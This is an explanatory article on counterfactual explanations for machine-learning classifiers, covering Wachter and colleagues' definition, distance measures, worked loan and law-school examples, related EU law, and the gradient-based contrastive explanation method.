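# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: how they are found by optimisation, and why the search is slow and brittle

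## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it leaves out

A counterfactual explanation explains an automated decision by describing a slightly different case that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out the form that most later work follows and gives the usual example. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The applicant learns one fact about how the bank's system treats applications like theirs, but not how the system works internally.

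The system in the example is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that measures how strongly the input favours a class, and then compare it with a threshold. An invented lender makes the parts visible. Suppose it looks only at income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

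score = income − 0.5 × debt

and suppose it approves everyone who reaches 40. Our applicant earns 30 and owes 10, scores 25, and gets a refusal. The pair (30, 10) is the original input, written x0. "Approve", the class the applicant asks about, is the target class. The inputs that score exactly 40 form a line in the plane of income and debt, and this line is the decision boundary: on one side of it the lender refuses, on the other it approves. A counterfactual is an altered version of x0 that the model places in the target class. Income of 45 with the debt unchanged is one, since it scores 40. Income of 40 with no debt is another. Clearing the debt alone brings the score only to 30, which still means a refusal.

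The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases, here 1 for income and −0.5 for debt. For this lender the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network it varies from point to point, and anyone who can read it knows which small change raises the score fastest at each point. The bank can read the gradient because it holds the model. An applicant, a journalist or an outside auditor has at most query access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but can't see its parameters or gradients. Researchers use the term black box for a model they can only query.

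### The contrastive question

"Why did the bank refuse me?" has too many true answers. The applicant's salary, the bank's tolerance for risk and the date it last retrained its model all played a part. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) that people who ask why usually have a contrast in mind, which narrows the answer. They are asking "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, which did not happen. For example, someone who asks why leaves turn yellow in November rather than in January wants to hear about the seasons, while someone who asks why they turn yellow rather than blue wants to hear about pigments, even though the fact is the same.

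Lipton proposed that a good answer cites a difference between the causal history of P and the history of not-Q. One of his examples is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Because few syphilis patients develop paresis, syphilis hardly explains why Jones has it. But syphilis does explain why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, if Smith never caught syphilis. Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences" (2017) and concluded that in everyday explanation people generally ask contrastive questions, often without stating the foil, and expect one or two selected causes in reply, seldom the full list.

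Classifiers suit this pattern well because the possible foils are the other classes. With two classes, there is only one possible foil. With a thousand, as in image labelling, the person asking has to supply Q, and "why a husky rather than a wolf?" will get a different answer from "why a husky rather than a cat?" A counterfactual explanation responds by producing an input for which Q holds and pointing to where it differs from x0. This is narrower than what Lipton had in mind, because it identifies differences between two inputs rather than differences in the causes of events.

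### The definition and its source

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the model returned score p because the variables V had the values v1, v2 and so on, and if V had instead had the values v1′, v2′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the model would have returned p′. Many such statements are true of any decision. They consider the ideal one to be the one that changes the values as little as possible.

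Wachter and colleagues reach this definition through the theory of knowledge. Philosophers who found "justified true belief" too weak as an account of knowledge proposed extra conditions. One of these is sensitivity, which requires that if p were false, the subject S would not believe p. Wachter and colleagues change the condition to "if q were false, S would not believe p". They argue that q then explains why S believes p, whether or not the belief is sound. For example, if a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust but does not justify it. Replacing S with a classifier and the belief with the classifier's output gives the loan statement.

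The phrase "as little as possible" comes from David Lewis, whose book *Counterfactuals* (1973) gave conditions under which an "if it had been" sentence is true. Roughly, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true when kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds that lack kangaroo tails and otherwise resemble ours as closely as that change permits. Worlds in which tailless kangaroos walk on crutches are too different from ours to count. Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow. The refused applicant already knows the desired outcome and needs to find a supposition that would lead to it. Finding one means searching the possible inputs for the nearest one that yields approval. This is an optimisation problem, with a loss that falls as the output gets closer to approval and rises with distance from the original input.

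Wachter and colleagues note two limits to the borrowing from Lewis. First, Lewis reached his alternative worlds through small "miracles", local breaches of natural law, whereas changing a variable's value by hand is closer to the "mini-surgeries" of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who models causation with systems of equations. Second, philosophers have argued for decades about how to measure closeness between worlds without settling it. A programmer has to choose a measure, because the search requires a number. For the invented lender, whether a £15,000 rise is nearer than a £10,000 rise plus £10,000 of repaid debt depends on the measure chosen.

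Wachter and colleagues think that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single nearest one, since the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter.

Older systems gave related explanations. Wachter and colleagues quote an expert system, a program built from hand-written rules, that recommends a tax cut because its preconditions, high inflation and a trade deficit, are both present. They point out that this can be restated as two counterfactuals, since the program would not recommend the cut if inflation were lower or if there were no trade deficit. Not every rule can be restated this way. MYCIN, a medical program that identified bacteria, had a rule that treated a negative gram stain and a round shape as strong evidence for the genus *Neisseria*. A sample that fails this rule might still get the same label by another path, so the rule alone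 does not determine what would have happened otherwise. The rules also took their inputs as given, so the tax program's explanation did not cover how high inflation must be to count as high.

The nearest forerunner in machine learning is David Martens and Foster Provost's 2014 work on document classifiers. Given a web page that a model has labelled "adult", their method looks for a small set of words whose removal would change the label. This is a counterfactual explanation, though they did not call it one. Wachter and colleagues credit it as the only earlier work in the field that intervenes on inputs to change the outcome, but object that its heuristic does not extend to adding words or to continuous quantities such as income.

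### Attribution, causation and fairness

A more familiar way to explain a classifier is feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the responsibility for the score. Suppose the invented lender's average applicant earns 46 and owes 8, and so scores 42. The refused applicant scores 17 points less, with income accounting for 16 points and debt for 1. Unlike a counterfactual, this ranks the features, but the calculation doesn't use the threshold of 40. A lender with the same formula and a threshold of 60 would give the applicant the same attribution, although the income needed for approval would be £65,000 instead of £45,000.

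Attribution gets harder when the score is not linear. LIME, a widely used method published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near x0 and uses that model to estimate each feature's importance. Wachter and colleagues object that every such method has to trade off how well the simple model imitates the complex one, how easy it is to understand, and how large a region it covers. In an appendix, they show that estimates of importance vary widely even for a function of one variable. A counterfactual avoids this difficulty because it reports an output of the model itself, but it describes the model at only two points. Wachter and colleagues also expect lay people to find counterfactuals easier to use. That is plausible, but they argue this from the form of the statement and did not test it with applicants.

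The loan statement is a claim about a program, although it sounds like one about the world. It means that if the input is 45 instead of 30 and everything else stays fixed, the output changes. Wachter and colleagues say that such statements require no knowledge of how the variables affect one another outside the model. In an applicant's life, however, everything else does not stay fixed. If the lender also counted years in the present job, an applicant who changed employers to earn £45,000 would reset that feature to zero and might be refused again, even though the explanation was true when the bank gave it. Wachter and colleagues suggest altering income and career together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possible world, but their definition does not require this. The omission matters most for recourse, which is a change that a person can actually make to obtain a different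 decision.

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017 as a test of whether a decision is fair to an individual. They suppose that the person had belonged to a different race or sex, use a causal model to work out what else would then have been different, and require that the decision stay the same. To find a counterfactual explanation, one instead starts with a different decision and searches for a change to the person that would produce it.

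The search for a counterfactual can change a person's race along with their other attributes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, on records of American law students to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. Fairness researchers use a version of this dataset because models trained on it tend to show bias against Black students. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. Under one of the distance measures they tried, the counterfactual for a Black student with a below-average prediction raised the grade-point average from 3.3 to 3.4, raised the exam score from 28.0 to 33.4, and changed the student's race to white. The counterfactual for a white student with a below-average prediction raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1,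 raised the grade-point average slightly, and left race unchanged.

The first answer is evidence that the network's treatment of that student depends on race, and a short argument shows why. Suppose the network ignored race. Then one could take the proposed counterfactual, change race back to its original value, and get the same prediction from an input closer to x0. The proposed counterfactual would not have been the nearest one after all. So a true nearest counterfactual never alters a feature that the model ignores, provided that the distance counts every alteration as a cost. (A search that stops short of the nearest point carries no such guarantee.)

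A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part in the decision. The same network, which does use race, produced such a counterfactual for the white student, presumably because changing race would have pushed this student's prediction further down. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They also caution anyone hoping to use the method against discrimination that showing a protected characteristic influenced a decision does not by itself show that the decision was illegal, and that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single cases can.

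### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues name three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a different result under the current model. The loan statement serves all three to some degree. The applicant learns that income mattered, has grounds for a complaint if the bank recorded the wrong income, and has a figure to aim for.

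A counterfactual explanation that mentions only income is a weak basis for contesting a refusal, because an error in the applicant's recorded debt could also have contributed to the decision. One that alters the applicant's age is useless for changing the outcome. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several varied counterfactuals, which would ease both problems. They also wanted organisations to give these explanations for favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, whether or not a human had taken part.

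Wachter and colleagues had a partly legal motive. Lawyers were then disputing whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contains a "right to explanation", and Wachter and colleagues held that it contains no binding one. They saw further obstacles to explanation, since complex models are hard to explain and companies want to protect trade secrets, keep other people's data private and prevent applicants from gaming the system. A counterfactual discloses so little that a company might offer it willingly.

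The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The judgment's text on BAILII, a free database of case law, records that the information the firm gave the customer showed very good credit standing. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), states that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and it "could in particular be appropriate" to say how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to describing a counterfactual, but the court does not require one. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful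 explanations" of decisions that rest on certain high-risk systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. *Article 86*, the European Commission's online text on the AI Act Service Desk, limits the right to cases that other EU law does not already cover. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the consumer federation BEUC, therefore concludes that the article gives way wherever the GDPR right applies. The article's present force is also doubtful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and did not amend Article 86, which therefore appears to apply already. But the same regulation postponed the rules that class these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and it exempts systems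 already in service by then unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this leaves today's credit models outside the article unless they are significantly redesigned.

Neither the Court's ruling nor Article 86 requires a company to show the applicant the model's parameters. The phrase "without opening the black box" in the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper applies to the person who receives the explanation, who does not see inside the model. The search that produces the explanation does use the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues run it with an optimiser of the kind that trains neural networks, and they call it efficient because modern models are differentiable, meaning that a program with access to the model can compute its gradients. A bank has that access. An auditor who can only query the model can check the bank's statement with a single query, by submitting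 the same application with an income of £45,000 and reading the result. To find out whether a smaller change would also have worked, the auditor has to run a separate search without gradients.

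## Choosing what counts as a small change

To find the nearest application that the bank would approve, a program needs a single number that measures how good each candidate x′ is. Wachter and colleagues use

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x0, x′)

and search for the x′ that makes it smallest. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate and y′ is the output the person wants. Their squared difference is the prediction loss, which reaches zero when the candidate hits the target. The second term, d(x0, x′), is the distance from the original input. The trade-off weight λ fixes how much extra distance a given improvement in the prediction is worth. Training a neural network means minimising a similar expression, except that there the data stay fixed and the network's weights change.

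The invented lender computes income − 0.5 × debt and approves at 40, and the applicant earns 30 and owes 10. Suppose d adds up the changes in the two features and λ is 0.1. The expression is then smallest at an income of 40 with the debt unchanged, because another £1,000 of income would add more to the distance than it would take off the prediction loss. But an applicant with those figures scores 35, so the lender still refuses. A larger λ brings the answer closer to the boundary, so the search raises λ until the output is near enough to the target. Some papers, such as *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019), attach the weight to the distance instead, so a larger weight has the opposite effect.

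When the model outputs a probability and y′ is 1, the squared prediction loss keeps pushing the candidate's output towards 1 even after it has passed the threshold for approval. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) therefore uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the output clears the threshold by a set margin.

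The prediction loss, whatever its form, hardly affects which counterfactual the applicant receives. Every point on the lender's decision boundary meets the target exactly, so the objective ranks these points only by their distance from the applicant.

### Three distances

Wachter and colleagues tried three. If Δk stands for the change in feature k, they are:

- plain squared distance: Σ Δk²
- squared distance scaled by spread: Σ Δk² / SDk, where SDk is the feature's standard deviation in the data
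- weighted absolute distance: Σ |Δk| / MADk, where MADk is the feature's median absolute deviation

They recommend the weighted absolute distance as a first choice, to be refined for the task at hand.

The MAD of a feature is the median distance of its values from their median. Five applicants who earn 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 (in thousands of pounds) have a median income of 30 and distances of 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, so the MAD is 10. If the richest earned 2,000 instead of 200, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise from about 69 to about 789, and dividing by it would make the same pay rise count as a much smaller change. Gower's distance, which *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses, is also sensitive to outliers, because it divides each difference by the feature's full range. Raising the top income to 2,000 would reduce a £15,000 pay rise from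 8% of the range to less than 1%.

The middle formula depends on the units of each feature because it divides a squared change by the standard deviation instead of the variance, which would be the natural divisor. Recording an exam score in tenths of a point multiplies its squared changes by 100 but its standard deviation only by 10, so the formula penalises the same change in the score ten times as much. The weighted absolute distance does not have this problem.

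Absolute distance also tends to give sparse answers, which change few features. In the lender example, the applicant needs 15 more points. Under plain squared distance, the best route is to earn 12 more and owe 6 less, for a total of 144 + 36 = 180, against 225 for a rise in income alone. Squaring makes the first small change in any feature add almost nothing to the total, so the best answer spreads the change over every feature that affects the score. Under absolute distance, each point gained adds 1 if it comes from income and 2 if it comes from debt, however far the applicant has already moved. The best answer therefore changes only income, again to £45,000.

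For linear classifiers, Artelt and Hammer show that minimising the weighted absolute distance is a linear programme. A linear programme has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region, and at the corners here most of the changes are exactly zero. A curved model doesn't guarantee this, because the feature that moves the prediction most for a given weighted distance can change along the way. A shorter distance also doesn't always mean fewer changes. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, listed credit counterfactuals in order of weighted absolute distance and found that the number of altered features went up and down along the list. Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) point out in *TABCF* that the number of altered features is not differentiable, so a gradient search cannot minimise it directly.

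### Five law students, three distances

The law-school network is a regression model that predicts a first-year grade rather than a class, on a scale where 0 is average. The target is therefore 0. The first two students have above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe what would lower their predicted grades. In the data, race is coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Each pair below gives the grade-point average and then the entrance exam score.

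| Student (race) | Prediction | Original | Plain squared, race free | Plain squared, race 0 or 1 | Scaled squared, race 0 or 1 | Weighted absolute, race 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 3.0, 39.0, race 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | 3.5, 47.9, race 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (Black) | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 3.5, 28.1, race −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
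| 4 (Black) | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 2.6, 28.6, race −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 (white) | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 2.9, 18.4, race −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

In the first set of answers, the search treats race as an ordinary number. The network accepts any number as input, and changing race by a whole unit counts as no larger a change than one exam mark, so most of the change is to race. Student 5 gets a race of −1.0, a value no real person could have.

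Wachter and colleagues then clamped race, running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and keeping the nearer result. All five results came out white, so both Black students change race under every distance. But under plain squared distance, some results now require grade averages outside the normal range of 0 to 4. Student 2 would need −1.6 and student 5 would need 8.4. These changes are small by the chosen measure. For student 5, moving the grade average by 5.7 and the exam score by 2.3 gives a squared distance of about 38. The answer under the weighted absolute distance, which raises the exam score by 16.6 and leaves the grades alone, gives about 276.

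Scaling by spread brings the grade averages back into a believable range, and the weighted absolute distance leaves them unchanged for all five students. Student 5's below-average prediction has now been explained by race, by grades and by the exam score. All three explanations come from the same network, and each describes an input that the network scores at about average.

The weighted absolute distance is also undefined for race. More than half the students share one value of race, so the median gap is zero and the formula divides by zero. Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, observes that this happens with any 0/1 feature and substitutes a rescaled standard deviation. This avoids dividing by zero, but it makes the size of a change depend on how rare a group is. Only 6% of the students in the data are Black, which gives race a standard deviation of about 0.24, so switching it counts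 as a move of about four standard deviations. In an evenly split population it would count as two. Russell warns that with changes of race so "heavily penalised", a slightly weaker racial bias might never have shown up in the counterfactuals, because changing the exam score would always have counted as a smaller change.

Russell's own run on the same students supports this, though it used a logistic regression instead of the neural network. Any one of three changes would drop the first student's prediction below average: an exam score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being Black. The nearest of these counterfactuals changes only the exam score.

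Numeric features can also have a MAD of zero, whenever more than half the cases share a value, as happens with capital gains in census records. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) then divides by a preset unit for the feature or, if there is none, by 0.000001. Dividing by 0.000001 makes a change of 1 count as a million, so the search in effect cannot change the feature.

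### Capped values in the diabetes data

Wachter and colleagues' second example is a classifier that estimates the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. It is another small network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and an output between 0 and 1. They asked what would have to differ for the risk to be 0.5, and measured the change with the weighted absolute distance. They also limited each feature to the range seen in the training data, which rules out answers like a grade average of 8.4.

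In the resulting counterfactuals, one woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin had been 154.3, and another if hers had been 169.5. A third would have needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These statements omit the women's actual readings, so a reader can't tell how far or in which direction each value moved. The caps also apply to each feature separately, so they would allow the highest number of pregnancies in the data to appear alongside the lowest age.

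All three distances ignore relationships between features, because they add up the change in each feature separately. Wachter and colleagues defend this for checking a record for mistakes. Errors in different fields are plausibly independent, and if they follow a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked at zero, with long tails), then minimising the weighted absolute distance finds the most probable set of errors that would account for the decision. The defence doesn't apply to someone who wants to change the outcome, because in practice the features change together.

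*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a linear model, minimising a squared loss plus a squared distance is the same as assuming that counterfactuals are equally likely to lie in any direction from the original input, regardless of where real data lie. The counterfactual it finds can therefore fall where there are almost no real cases. The paper derives a distance that uses the covariance of the features, which measures how strongly each pair varies together.

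The Mahalanobis distance, which *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) generalises, is the classical way to account for correlations between features when measuring a change. Suppose income and debt each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because people who earn more also borrow more. Raising both by 1 has the same Euclidean distance as raising income by 1 and cutting debt by 1. But the second change has three times the Mahalanobis distance of the first, since few people in the data earn a lot and owe little. The counterfactuals can be less sparse as a result, because changing several correlated features often gives a smaller distance than changing one.

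### Who sets the exchange rate

Each of these distances sets how much change in one feature counts as equal to a given change in another. Suppose two lenders use the invented formula with the same threshold but have different customers. At the first, the MAD is £8,000 for income and £10,000 for debt, so a £15,000 rise in income has a distance of 15/8, or about 1.9, while a £10,000 rise with the debt cleared has a distance of 10/8 + 10/10 = 2.25. At the second, debts vary more and their MAD is £20,000, which reduces the distance of the combined change to 10/8 + 10/20 = 1.75. Although the two models are identical, the first lender will tell the applicant to earn £45,000, and the second will say to earn £40,000 and clear the debt.

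Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, illustrate this with income and time in a job. Scaling features by one lender's data might make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's data might make it equivalent to $10,000. They call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's side, since the spread of a feature among past customers doesn't show how hard it is for this person to change. They would prefer a scale based on how much money, effort or time the change would take. But this differs from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by collecting more information about its customers' private lives.

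Even a perfect measure of how hard each feature is to change would mainly help applicants who want to succeed next time. For an applicant who suspects discrimination, the features that are hardest to change may matter most. Barocas and colleagues warn that a distance that favours easy changes can leave applicants believing that the outcome was within their control when the decision depended largely on race.

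No distance can fully capture how hard some changes are, because a mathematical distance is the same in both directions. A person's age can go from 30 to 35 in five years, but it can't go from 35 to 30. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual remedy, assigning an infinite distance to forbidden changes, as an ad hoc fix.

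People's judgements of counterfactuals apparently don't closely track the standard measures of a small change. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including absolute distance and the number of altered features, and found generally weak correlations that varied between datasets. A moderate correlation remains possible, because with 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset the study could reliably detect only strong ones. All the examples also came from a single method.

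### Categories without an order

Housing status, occupation and marital status have no natural numerical values. The usual solution is one-hot coding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column: renting becomes (1, 0, 0), owning (0, 1, 0) and living with parents (0, 0, 1). Any switch turns one column off and another on, so before any weighting, all categories are equally far apart. *CardiCat* (2025), a paper on generating artificial tables of data, criticises one-hot coding for ignoring how the values relate to one another. With education coded this way, going from a school certificate to a doctorate counts as the same size of change as going to a bachelor's degree.

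A gradient search also moves through the values in between, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), which would mean half renting and half owning and matches no real category. Mothilal and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the columns of each feature to sum to 1 and, at the end, pick the category with the largest value. But (0.5, 0.5, 0) already sums to 1, and rounding it to a single category can change the model's output. Clamping every category in turn, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, soon takes too many runs. Russell estimated about four million for one home-loan dataset, and instead used exact solvers that rule out fractions.

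To measure distance, Mothilal and colleagues average the MAD-scaled changes over the numeric features and score each categorical feature 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. They considered basing the score on how common each category is, but decided against it because a new degree is hard to get however many people hold one. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) still describes a MAD-scaled numeric distance plus a count of changed categories as common practice. Adding the two without weights implicitly treats a new degree as equal to a pay rise of one MAD. *ElliCE* (2026) allows a separate weight for each categorical feature, but someone has to choose those weights.

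These conversions can bias the explanations towards one kind of feature. Panagiotou and colleagues tested several methods on five financial and census datasets and reported what they call feature-type bias, such as a tendency to change mostly numeric features. The version of Wachter and colleagues' method they tested keeps every categorical feature fixed, so its explanations can never include a change to a categorical feature, however much the model relies on it.

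Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, instead learn the distances between categories. One of their two measures compares the model's average prediction for each category. If a model approves 30% of renters, 35% of people living with parents and 70% of owners, the first two groups are close together and owners are far from both. The other measure ignores the model and compares how the remaining features are distributed within each category, so two levels of education are close if the people who hold them have similar jobs, hours and ages. With either measure, the method places the categories along a line, searches along it, and converts the result to the nearest category before querying the model. On census data, the second measure put the levels of education in a sensible order, whereas ordering them by frequency did not.

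The distance based on other features can fail when the categories are unrelated to those features, and Van Looveren and Klaise suggest using predictions in that case. But a distance based on predictions puts two categories far apart when the model treats them differently, so the switches most likely to change a decision also count as the largest changes. A single line also can't represent every pattern of distances. If three categories are all equally different from one another, one of them still has to sit between the other two, closer to each than they are to each other.

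## Running the gradient search and setting the trade-off weight

Once the distance measure is chosen, the search starts at the original input, computes the direction in which the objective falls fastest, moves a short way in that direction and repeats. The length of each move is the gradient's magnitude times the step size. The end point depends heavily on the trade-off weight λ, as a model with a single feature shows.

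Suppose the model's output is the feature itself, f(x) = x. The original input is 0, the target output is 1, and the model assigns the target class when its output is at least 0.9. With squared distance, the search minimises λ(x − 1)² + x², and setting the derivative to zero gives x = λ/(1 + λ). With absolute distance, it minimises λ(x − 1)² + |x|. Moving from 0 towards 1 increases the distance at a rate of 1 and initially reduces the weighted prediction loss at a rate of 2λ, so the minimum stays at x = 0 for any λ up to 0.5. For larger λ, it is at x = 1 − 1/(2λ).

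| λ | Answer with squared distance | Answer with absolute distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The search therefore fails for every λ below 9 with squared distance and below 5 with absolute distance, however long it runs. These thresholds don't carry over to other models. If the output rises a tenth as fast, so that f(x) = x/10, they become 900 and 50. Recording the feature in different units can cause this change. In a neural network the slope also varies from one input to the next, so a λ that works for one applicant can fail for another. Seldon's *CF*, a documentation page for its open-source explanation library Alibi, warns that the best λ varies between datasets, between cases in the same dataset and between target classes.

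A hinge loss makes λ easier to choose. If the prediction loss is 0.9 − x below the boundary and zero above it, and distance is measured as an absolute difference, the answer is 0 for any λ below 1 and 0.9 for any λ above 1. A λ that is too large no longer pushes the answer past the boundary, but one that is too small still produces no counterfactual.

### Pertinent negatives and pertinent positives

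In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a complete search around a hinge loss, called the contrastive explanation method. They took the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, whose presence is enough to support the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because the diagnosis would change if the patient had them.

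For an image of a white digit on black, the method treats a black pixel as an absent feature. The search for a pertinent negative may only brighten pixels, and aims to find the smallest such change that alters the predicted class. A pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual that only adds features, and Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, compute it as an ordinary counterfactual. The search for a pertinent positive may only keep or dim the digit's pixels. It aims to find a small part of the digit that the network still places in the original class when shown alone, so the result is not a counterfactual.

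To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for the change δ that minimises the sum of four terms:

- λ × max(score of the original class − highest other score, −κ)
- β × Σ|δi|
- Σδi²
- γ × the squared rebuilding error of x0 + δ

(Dhurandhar and colleagues write c for λ.)

The first term is the prediction loss. Suppose the network gives an image a score of 8 for "3" and 6 for "5", the next-highest class. The loss is the difference, 2. If an added stroke changes the scores to 6 and 7, the difference becomes −1. With a margin κ of 0, the loss can't fall below 0, so it no longer affects the search. With a κ of 3, the loss keeps falling until "5" leads by 3.

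The second and third terms form an elastic net, a penalty that combines absolute and squared distance. The absolute part keeps most pixels unchanged, and the squared part discourages large changes to any single pixel.

The last term relies on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that x0 + δ looks unlike a real digit, though this signal is imperfect. For a pertinent positive, the method feeds δ alone to the classifier and the autoencoder, and reverses the difference in the first term so that the original class has to score higher than the others.

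### One pass through the loop

Absolute distance has a kink at zero, where its gradient is undefined. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore use FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which handles the absolute-distance term separately. For example, three pixels might have current changes of 0.30, 0.05 and 0, with a step size of 0.01 and β = 0.1.

1. The gradient step uses every term except the absolute one. If the gradients are −10, −4 and 20, the changes become 0.40, 0.09 and −0.20.
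2. The shrinkage step moves each change towards zero by 0.1 and sets anything smaller than that to zero, which leaves 0.30, 0 and −0.10.
3. The projection step puts each change back into its allowed range. Pixels may only brighten, so −0.10 becomes 0.
4. The momentum step carries on a little in the direction of recent progress. If the first pixel's change was 0.20 after the previous pass, the next pass might start from 0.35 instead of 0.30.

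In textbook FISTA, the amount of shrinkage is the step size times β, which is 0.001 here. Dhurandhar and colleagues' formula shrinks by β itself, as does the library code in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*. Without the autoencoder term, an unchanged pixel therefore stays unchanged unless its gradient exceeds 10, compared with 0.1 in the textbook version. The method starts with λ at 0.1, so the difference between the class scores would have to change by more than 100 per unit of brightness for the pixel to move, and early searches can easily return an untouched image for this reason alone.

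The step size also falls during a run while the shrinkage stays the same, so changes made early can return to zero near the end. This does little harm, because the method returns the point with the smallest elastic-net penalty among all those in the run that satisfy the prediction loss, rather than the last point reached.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues first applied their method to a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For one "3", the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a "5". For a "4", it was a line that closes the top to make a "9". They ran the method with γ at 0, which leaves out the autoencoder, and at 100. With the autoencoder, the added strokes were thicker and easier to recognise, and the pertinent positives covered more of the digit. This comparison rests on selected images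 that readers judge by eye.

The second test used a company's records of millions of invoices, which its staff had labelled as low, medium or high risk. A network classified them with 91.6% accuracy. Domain experts then judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class, and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of those from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network to give each input a share. Neither LIME nor LRP identifies pertinent positives, so Dhurandhar and colleagues instead used the features that each method rated as supporting the prediction.

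With 45 invoices, the lead over LRP is about one invoice, and the lead over LIME is less than two. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of invoices (90.3% of 45 is 40.6), so they presumably average over several judgements per invoice. The test supports the claim that experts found the explanations reasonable, but not that they preferred them to the alternatives. For pertinent negatives, there is no figure from another method to compare with.

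One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor in a high-risk country and was for a risky type of goods. The pertinent negative was an entry on a government list of suspect businesses, which would have made the invoice high-risk. This prediction loss can be satisfied by any class other than the original, so the foil was high risk, which was nearer than low risk. A vendor who wants to know why the invoice wasn't low-risk therefore gets no answer.

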